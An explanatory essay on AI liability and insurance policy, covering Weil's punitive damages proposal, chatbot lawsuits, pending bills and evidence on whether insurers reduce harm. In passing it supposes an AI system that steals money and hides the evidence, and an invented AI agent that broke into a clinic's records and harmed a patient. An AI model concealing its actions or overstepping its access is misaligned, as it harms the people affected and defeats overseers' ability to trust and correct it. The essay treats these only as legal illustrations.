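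Weil's answer is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a harm that the company can pay for, but that could easily have been much worse, the court would also charge the company for the risk of the worse outcome. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he imagines a system that has two ways to go badly wrong. It could kill a million people, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or it could wipe out humanity, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. If a life is valued at about $10 million, as American regulators value it, the first risk adds $1 billion to the expected harm and the second adds $80 billion, even without counting future generations.

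The extra damages would depend on how closely the smaller harm is related to the disaster. Suppose one AI system steals money and hides the evidence, while another gives a patient an outdated drug dose. A developer that learns to detect and prevent concealment may also make a disaster less likely, but one that updates its list of drugs probably won't. Weil would therefore put most of the extra damages on cases like the theft.

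Weil thinks strict liability has one important advantage over regulation, because it doesn't require the government to know how to make AI safe. The companies have most of the expertise, and liability leaves it to them to work out how. A company that saw a one in a million chance of extinction might wait six months for better tools, even if no regulator had thought of requiring the delay. Weil doesn't oppose safety regulation, but he wants any new statute to state clearly that complying with it doesn't block lawsuits.

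### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is about a million deaths at the regulators' price. The expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for is

$10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion

The model also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a related harm of $100 million, for which the developer can pay. Ordinary compensation would cost it $5 million on average, which is tiny compared with the $10 billion. If the smaller harm happens, the court can correct the difference by adding

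$10 billion ÷ 1/20 = $200 billion

The developer then faces a 1 in 20 chance of paying an extra $200 billion, which raises its expected payment by $10 billion. The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe | Chance of the $100 million harm | Extra damages per smaller case | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | $200 billion | 2,000 to 1 |
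| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | $20 billion | 200 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | 100,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | $20 billion | 200 to 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 | $200 million | 2 to 1 |

If the developer halves the chance of the smaller harm without changing the chance of the catastrophe, the extra damages per case double to $400 billion and its expected payment stays the same. If it halves the chance of the catastrophe, the extra damages halve too. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil presents this as a strength of his formula, because a company gains by reducing the danger that the law can't otherwise reach. But a company that eliminated the smaller harms altogether would never pay the extra damages, however dangerous its model remained.

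Experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by much more than the factor of a thousand between the top and bottom rows. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts and a jury to choose a figure. He says the jury would only have to decide how risky the people who released the system should have thought it was, not how dangerous AI is in general, and the way the system failed would give some evidence about that. He thinks wildly inconsistent juries are acceptable as long as they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. That seems reasonable for a car maker with hundreds of cases a year, but an AI developer might face only one case of this kind and might not survive it.

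A $200 billion award also runs into the problem that punitive damages were meant to solve, because the developer may be unable to pay it. A developer worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss from the smaller harm is at most $2.5 billion, a quarter of what Weil wants. That is still 500 times the $5 million that compensation alone would cost on average, so the plan could do a lot of good even if it works imperfectly. But if the smaller harm happens at most once, the punitive damages can't be less than $10 billion, which is about the largest insurance policy Weil believes is currently available. They could be small only if the harm were likely to happen several times. Weil's paper assumed that companies could insure up to $1 trillion, but in the interview he prefers to start with a low figure and let a company show that it can buy more cover.

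### The constitutional limit

American courts could not award anything like $200 billion under current law. They allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a careful company held strictly liable would owe none. Weil thinks changing this would probably take legislation.

The Constitution is a harder obstacle, because a legislature can't repeal it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages against an insurance company that had done $1 million of harm to a couple it insured. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. It added that the limit may be as low as one to one when compensatory damages are substantial.

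In the worked example, a nine-to-one ratio allows $900 million of punitive damages. With compensation included, the developer's expected payment is $50 million, or half a percent of the $10 billion. At a one-to-one ratio, the expected payment is $10 million. The nine-to-one limit would be enough only if the chance of the catastrophe were about 1 in 220,000 or lower.

The Supreme Court has sometimes considered potential harm as well as actual harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the claimant, and that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. Weil's extra damages are almost entirely for harm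 to such people. A legislature might try to collect the money as a tax or a fine, and his paper suggests sending part of it to an AI safety fund. But a fine would have to comply with the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines, and a tax would require the government to estimate the risk before anyone went to court. Unless the Court changes its position, the United States can adopt Weil's strict liability far more easily than his punitive damages.

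### Chatbots in court

Courts have so far dealt mostly with the more basic question of whether an AI system is a product at all. In October 2024, the mother of a Florida boy who had killed himself sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. The companies argued that a chatbot is a service, which product liability does not cover, and that its messages were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let the product claims go ahead. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge focused on features of the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not on the ideas in the chatbot's messages. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the messages were protected speech.

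*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a narrow precedent. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any jury heard it. As National Law Review points out, the decision applied Florida law and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A group of similar cases against OpenAI is still pending in a San Francisco court. In one early case, the parents of a teenager who killed himself in April 2025 sued OpenAI. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* lists their claims, which include both strict liability and negligence for the same design and missing warnings. Pleading both is sensible when nobody knows which claim a court will accept.

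Another case is more relevant to harm by users who can't be found. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman says that xAI's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), she sued only the company that made the tool, and didn't identify the users who typed the requests. Her claims include strict product liability and negligence. If she wins, claimants may not need to trace an anonymous user as long as the model's developer is known and within the court's reach.

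Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company's court papers listed assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each. The company hopes to settle the remaining claims through the bankruptcy process. The lawsuits alone don't explain the bankruptcy, since the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on computing and staff. But the company in the best-known American case about AI and product liability may turn out to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it could owe, over harms to individual families, which are far smaller in scale than Weil's catastrophes.

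### New laws and bills

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive still covers AI systems, although Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the EU had dropped that part of its rules. The EU did abandon a separate directive on AI liability.

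The directive would help the injured patient in the invented case, but the clinic couldn't use it to recover the cost of repairing its records, because only individuals can claim. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. In most circumstances, a developer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could matter for AI, because developers often don't understand why a model misbehaves.

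In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would declare AI systems to be products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. In design cases, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. Strict liability would also require a defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes it as covering unreasonably dangerous defects present at deployment. A company that deploys the system would be liable if it substantially changed the system without permission or deliberately misused it. The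 Act would also apply to harm that occurred before it passed if the lawsuit was filed afterwards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Axios called a law on intimate images the main federal AI statute so far.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is much stricter. A chatbot provider would have to pay for any injury a user suffers from using its chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. Today, a claimant in New Jersey must show a defect, and a company can defend itself by showing that no practical safer design existed. National Law Review notes that the bill doesn't make clear whether either rule would survive. "Provider" includes anyone who makes a chatbot available, so a shop with a customer service bot on its website could be liable too. The bill would therefore still apply to local businesses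 even if they all switched to downloaded models. But it would not cover the patient in the invented case, who was not a user.

Supporters say that New Jersey's A5607 follows a model bill by three advocacy groups, Winters, Williams and Bouffard's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). A5607 was introduced on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044*, which has almost the same liability rule, went back to the Rules Committee in March.

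Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is aimed at people like the patient. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them. Trahan released it on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, the stage before a formal bill. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is a narrower proposal about agents that hack.

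The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, is the closest proposal to Weil's first step. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophes that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. In a summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. It also objects that developers use contracts to pass liability to small businesses that can't test or repair the model. The bill would void contracts that make others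 cover the developer's liability.

| Measure | Latest status | Would it cover the injured patient? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the US Senate, September 2025 | Probably, if the agent was defective |
| New Jersey A5607 | In the Assembly Appropriations Committee since 19 October 2026 | No, she was not a user |
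| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 | Yes, judging by its stated aim |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model bill, July 2026 | No, the harm was too small |

Weil wants large awards in small cases, because the company can still pay them. The institute's model bill instead makes liability strict only when the harm is so large that the company may not be able to pay, and it leaves smaller cases to existing law. The bill can still cover some smaller harms, because it adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months. A company with hundreds of millions of users might reach 100 deaths without any single disaster.

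The spread of AI capabilities is also a problem for the bill. It covers only developers that have carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and it exempts deployers and users from its strict liability. As algorithms improve, a developer could build an equally dangerous model below that threshold and fall outside the bill. The bill would still bind today's largest companies, but it is close to being a rule about who builds AI. A5607 would lose far less of its coverage as AI spreads, but it does much less to address catastrophes.

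### Cost, courts and disclosure

Ball's main worry about liability is its effect on innovation. He points out that American law has protected many new technologies from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media, and that software has had similar protection in practice. He fears that unrestricted liability would stop software's growth. He also distrusts the courts, and compares claimants' results there to a casino's. Judges and juries built America's strict product liability largely without a legislative vote, and Ball thinks that carefully drafted limits on liability tend to erode.

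Strict liability would make these cases more predictable in one respect, since the two sides would no longer argue about what a careful developer does. The size of the award would still be hard to predict, and Weil's plan would make it much harder. Ball's objection is therefore weaker against plain strict liability than against Weil's punitive damages. Ball doesn't defend the status quo either. He considers doing nothing the riskiest course for AI companies, because a court could impose liability at any time. As a compromise, he suggests protecting companies from lawsuits if they follow recognised safety practices or accept a central regulator.

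Ball is more enthusiastic about contracts. AI programs could negotiate terms for each use, with a florist getting more generous cover than a hospital, and developers that took part would be protected from tort claims. This could work well between a developer and its customers, but it is much less attractive for the patient in the invented case, who never agreed to anything and would lose her right to sue the developer. Ball suggests that the contracts could compensate outsiders and that lawmakers could set minimum terms, but then much of the protection would come from lawmakers rather than the contracts.

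Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, has a different objection. His *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) disputes the common argument that AI companies should pay for every injury because AI is too hard to understand for claimants to prove fault. According to the abstract, the problem is duplicate insurance. Most patients have already paid for health insurance. If AI companies also have to insure against the same hospital bills, they will raise their prices, and the public will pay for the same cover twice. Strict liability might make AI safer and still leave people worse off if the extra insurance costs more than the safety is worth.

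Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict liability prevents $30 million of injuries a year and adds $50 million in duplicate premiums and legal costs. The public loses $20 million a year. If strict liability prevented $80 million of injuries at the same added cost, the public would gain $30 million. Geistfeld's argument shows that supporters need to estimate both figures, but not which is larger. The argument is also much weaker for catastrophes, since few people have insurance large enough to cover one, and Weil's extra damages are meant to prevent the disaster rather than pay medical bills.

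Kyle Logue offers a partial reply in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*. He argues that for some kinds of AI, liability without fault can deter harm better and share risk more fairly than negligence, and he proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. An agency would pay fixed benefits, and victims would give up their right to sue under state law for the harms the scheme covers. This would make awards more predictable, which answers part of Ball's complaint, but it would rule out Weil's punitive damages in those cases. Logue reaches a different conclusion about financial and legal advice. Geistfeld doesn't reject all strict liability. His later paper, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues for reviving an older form of it for products that malfunction.

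Ball also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes. The possible losses are so extreme, he writes, that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. Weil's plan partly addresses this, because a manager who ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster may still pay attention to a 1 in 20 chance of a lawsuit. But the plan depends on smaller harms coming first, and the constitutional limit makes the lawsuit much less threatening than Weil intended.

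Some critics would give liability a supporting role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Ramakrishnan has since added a more troubling objection in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Society depends heavily on developers to find the dangers in their own systems, and the fear of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look, or to keep quiet about what they find.

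Weil's plan could make this worse. If a developer's own staff estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, that estimate would be a claimant's best evidence for a $200 billion award. Weil would also charge companies for risks they should have known about, so deliberate ignorance would not be a complete defence. But a jury would have trouble deciding what a company should have found in tests it never ran. A law could require companies to run the tests and report the results, but a regulator would then have to decide which tests were necessary, a question Weil had hoped to leave to the companies.

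## Compulsory insurance and whether insurers reduce harm

Strict liability is a much weaker deterrent for a judgment-proof company, which has nothing more to lose once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it. This is the main reason campaigners for strict liability often ask for compulsory insurance as well.

### How premiums could supply the missing incentive

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer owns $1 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. It could halve that chance by spending $50 million a year on security. Society would gain, because the spending would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose at most the $1 billion it owns, so the spending would reduce its own expected losses by only $5 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend the money.

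If the law requires the developer to carry $20 billion of cover, an insurer has to charge at least $200 million a year to break even. If the insurer can see that the developer has better security, it can cut the premium to $100 million, which leaves the developer $50 million ahead after paying for the security. The insurer can also send auditors, make the precaution a term of the policy or refuse cover. Where insurance is compulsory, a developer that every insurer refused would have to close.

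| Situation | Yearly saving from the $50 million of security | Does the developer spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | No |
| Insurer can check the security | $100 million | Yes |
| Insurer charges the same regardless | Nothing | No |
| Policy requires the security | Keeps its right to operate | Yes, if it stays in business |

The third row shows moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Without insurance the developer had a small reason to be careful, and the policy removed it. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of any loss.

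Compulsory insurance reduces harm only if insurers add more care than moral hazard takes away. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurers could do so for frontier AI if legislators design the insurance requirement well. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up that could profit from such a law. He says that AIUC did not fund the research and that he finished it before joining.

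### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

Trout found that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, paid out at most a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several policies, and he estimated that one company could buy at most about $20 billion in coverage. He then asked whether each leading developer could have paid that much from its own funds in mid-2025.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay for the damage from an accident, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere clearly could not, with yearly revenue of $100 million or less. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had little cash to spare but might have raised the money if the accident had not scared investors away.

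Both companies are far larger now. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI was seeking money at nearly five times the $300 billion valuation in Trout's paper. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, but even half that figure would be many times the $3.7 billion OpenAI took in during 2024. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion when Trout wrote and more than $65 billion in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). At those rates, either company takes in $20 billion in less than four months.

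OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both pass Trout's test today. Revenue isn't spare cash, and a valuation is only what investors would pay under favorable conditions, but if OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion, it would still be worth $28 billion after losing 98% of its value.

The test measures how much insurers can cover, which may be far less than the damage AI could cause. By Trout's figures, the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, so $20 billion would cover a very bad accident of that type. But the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. All American property and liability insurers together had a financial cushion of about $1.1 trillion, so a loss on the pandemic's scale would leave them judgment-proof too.

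For losses up to about $20 billion, judgment-proofness is therefore now mainly a problem among small developers, companies that modify downloaded models, and businesses like the travel agency whose agent broke into a clinic. Their number grows as capabilities spread. Individual users are often even less able to pay. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that a terrorist group would owe damages for an attack but would hardly care, because no court could collect much from it.

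### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, shows how little may be left when a smaller AI company fails. It reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). By 3 December 2026, less than two months after filing for bankruptcy (Character Technologies, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), it was seeking approval for two sales worth $44.7 million in total, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026). State attorneys general opposed the sales.

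The sales would bring in less than 5% of the 2023 valuation. Investors had paid in large part for the company's people, many of whom had left. Mint notes that Google licensed the technology and rehired the two founders in 2024, and that Disney later hired the chief executive and several technical staff. Trout had warned that a start-up's algorithms, brand and employees may be worth little to creditors, partly because California doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor.

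Some reports blame Character.AI's bankruptcy partly on lawsuits, and the company has encouraged that reading. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* says the company attributed its failure to high development costs. Its monthly losses favour the development-cost explanation, since they would have used up its assets within about a year even if it had paid claimants nothing. The lawsuits and state investigations may well have put off investors and buyers, so it is fair to call them a contributing cause, but nobody has shown that they were decisive.

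Families who settled earlier in 2026 had also sued Google, which could pay. Anyone who now has a claim against Character Technologies alone will compete with other creditors. The company owes more than $50 million, so if the proceeds of the two sales are most of what it has left, it can't pay everyone in full. Compulsory insurance could have set money aside for injured users, even if it had not made the chatbot safer.

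### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the main argument for compulsory insurance and was surprised to conclude otherwise. He does not think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because other pressures matter more.

The leading companies believe they are racing for an enormous market, and work on rare disasters wins few customers. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy much of it. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power, but each company would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. The company most willing to race ahead is also probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that covered all of them would have a reason to pay for shared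 research, and it would lose money if it underestimated the danger too.

These pressures are weaker for ordinary product faults. A company whose chatbot invents refund policies will lose customers, so it already has a reason to fix the problem. Trout therefore wants compulsory insurance only for catastrophes and considers a broader duty nearly useless.

| | Broad duty | Trout's narrow duty |
|---|---|---|
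| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of a power grid or a biological attack |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the company's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no such subsidiaries |
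| Expected result | Cheap policies and little prevention | One specialised insurer that studies and limits the risk |

The rule about subsidiaries matters because companies such as Google and Microsoft already own "captives", insurers that cover only their parent. A captive is not independent of its parent and does nothing about the race between companies.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects no insurer to sell cover much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association.

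At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. OpenAI could pay that from a day or so of revenue, but Cohere's entire 2025 revenue might not have been enough. Trout suggests reducing the required cover for smaller developers. That would keep them in business, but it would weaken the requirement for the companies least able to pay for an accident.

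Strict liability would make his plan work better. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping everyone's standards low, and might even oppose safety research that would raise them. If companies had to pay for accidents regardless of fault, the insurer could save money only by preventing accidents or by disputing who caused them.

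One weakness of a mutual is that the companies it is supposed to restrain would own it. Trout replies that no single member would control the board. But the members might all agree on lenient rules, particularly if a competitor abroad didn't have to join.

The larger difficulty is that Trout's mandate applies only to a short list of frontier developers, so it has much the same weakness as a licence when capabilities spread. It would cover each new frontier model but not a hundred smaller companies that have last year's capabilities. A duty on deployers to insure would still cover those companies, but it is close to the broad duty that Trout thinks would do little for safety. Campaigners for compulsory insurance need to say whether they want it for frontier developers or for deployers.

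### What insurers did about hacking

Insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than two decades. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think the results should discourage anyone who expects insurers to make AI safe. The first problem they describe is that insurers lacked data. Companies rarely had to report an attack unless it exposed personal information, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Early policies covered little except data breaches, because state laws had produced some records of those.

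Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. More intrusive checks would have driven customers to competitors. As a result, most premiums depended on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing, as in the third row of the invented example.

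Past claims were also a poor guide, because attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received an unexpected surge of claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

After an attack, the insurer often supplied lawyers to manage the investigation. Some of these lawyers preferred that investigators not write down which safeguards had failed, in case a claimant obtained the report. This gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of lawsuits makes developers hide what they know. It also deprived insurers of the evidence they needed to learn which safeguards work.

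Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find AI even harder. Insurers can count crashes of self-driving cars, but the victim of a hack may never learn that an AI model wrote the malicious code. Few insurers employ anyone who could audit a model. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather governments required companies to report incidents, so that people can learn what goes wrong and how often.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) agrees about reporting but thinks they give up too early. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and have largely agreed to require measures such as a second login step. AI may be easier to examine than some older risks, because testers can attack a model cheaply and safely before an insurer agrees to cover it, whereas nobody could melt down a nuclear reactor as a test.

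Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. If the hypothetical developer's premium depends only on its number of customers, doubling that number raises the premium from $200 million to $400 million. Better security would not lower its premium, but the developer would have a reason to expand more slowly. That would help if competition is making companies release AI too widely, as he believes, but it would slow careful companies as much as reckless ones.

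Trout's figures show that cyber insurers usually price the total risk well. In 2017, NotPetya alone caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. Trout blames the later losses on the pandemic, when people suddenly began working from home on poorly protected computers. But if the surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can't explain all of it.

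An insurer can also make money while its customers suffer as many attacks as ever, as long as it raises prices and excludes the worst cases, and Trout acknowledges that cyber policies contain many exclusions. The cyber record therefore supports Schwarcz and Wolff's main point, that insurers did not make most customers safer, at least until recently. Trout's better evidence comes from nuclear power, where a few specialised insurers cover a few large plants.

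### Nuclear power, pollution and cars

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities would not build nuclear plants without insurance and insurers would not sell enough of it. The Act made operators carry private cover and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the private cover. Each site must now carry $500 million of it. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of their reactors, whichever company was at fault. The Act caps the industry's liability at the combined total of about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

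American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more for those that score badly. Its scores tend to agree with the government regulator's findings. Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The best-known government estimate had been one in every 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an accident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. However, insurers tend to overcharge for unfamiliar risks, so their high figure may partly reflect caution about their own money.

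Price-Anderson is a good model for Trout's mandate in some ways, since it covers a few large companies and rare disasters. But a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas a developer may replace its model within months. Most of the utilities that built the American plants also had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. And the insurance has always worked alongside a public regulator that licenses every reactor, strictly limits who may build one, and can shut any of them down, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed to the industry's improvement.

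Evidence from pollution better isolates the effect of liability. In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up after its subsidiary. Some regional courts already followed that rule, so *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants where the law changed with plants where it didn't. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution, mainly because they spent less on controlling it.

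For AI, this implies that a legislature should not let a rich developer put its riskiest products in a subsidiary with few assets. The effect may differ in size for AI, because regulators could measure this pollution and knew which plant it came from. The study also does not show whether an insurer would have made the plants as careful as they were before.

Underground fuel tanks provide a better test of insurance. Petrol stations are often small businesses, so a heavy fine for a leak may bankrupt the owner, and no agency can inspect all of them. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work here, because an insurer charges more for old or badly equipped tanks before they leak.

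Michigan stopped paying for cleanups from a state fund in the 1990s and left station owners to buy private insurance. A companion study by Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20% compared with what would otherwise have happened, or over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years.

Michigan's result is encouraging for requiring AI deployers to carry insurance, since they are also numerous, often small and hard to inspect. But an insurer can learn a lot about a tank from its age and material, because thousands of leaks had shown which tanks fail. No comparable list of risk factors exists for AI agents. Part of Michigan's gain may also have come from ending a state fund that charged careful and careless owners the same, so the study compares risk-based pricing with flat pricing more than it compares insurance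 with no insurance.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to obtain cover for environmental damage. Many small producers left the business, and environmental outcomes improved. The rule worked partly by making it too expensive for some producers to operate. A strict insurance requirement for AI could also push out small companies, which is a drawback for people who favor liability because it lets small companies take part.

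Compulsory car insurance has a worse record. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from every American state between 1970 and 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. They found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers had insurance, presumably because insured drivers took less care. Laws that limited injured people's right to sue and made them claim from their own insurers instead raised deaths by about 6%.

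Car insurers know much less about how each customer behaves than nuclear insurers do, and the same would probably be true of an insurer covering thousands of businesses that use AI. But car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for airbags, which made driving safer for everyone. That benefit is hard to detect by comparing states, because safer cars are sold in all of them. Insurers did these things as a group, which fits Trout's argument for a single AI insurer better than the idea that each policy makes its owner more careful.

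### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Most businesses that use AI have no insurance policy that mentions it. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies. Insurers call this silent cover. They have not charged for the risk and may not know they hold it. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters surveyed thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only about one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

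Silent cover helps claimants because American courts tend to read an unclear policy in the customer's favour, so the travel agency's ordinary policy might have paid the injured patient. But insurers have started to remove the ambiguity. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, has written generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. If the agency's insurer added one, the patient could win her case and still go unpaid because the agency lacked the money.

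Trout wrote in January 2026 that two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also could not buy as much cover as they wanted, because insurers were reluctant to take on lawsuits worth billions. The legal argument behind a claim can also affect whether the insurer pays. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* describes how people suing Meta blame the design of its platforms instead of what users posted, since federal law shields platforms from claims about posts. Insurers then generally cite that framing when they refuse to pay. Many lawsuits over chatbots also concern design, so the argument that saves a case from dismissal could leave the defendant without insurance.

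New companies such as AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are trying to fill the gap by offering dedicated AI cover or helping other insurers price it. Trout and colleagues describe the first policies as inconsistent. They think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, but only if insurers share incident data, agree on definitions and test the systems themselves. They also think that waiting for enough claims to calculate a price won't work, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

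Insurers could also leave the market suddenly. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion under policies that had included terrorism for no extra charge. Many then excluded it or raised their prices sharply, and at Chicago's O'Hare airport the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Construction projects stalled until the government intervened, because banks would not lend without insurance. A first AI disaster could have a similar effect on businesses that had nothing to do with it. If insurance were compulsory, they might have to stop using AI until somebody agreed to cover them.

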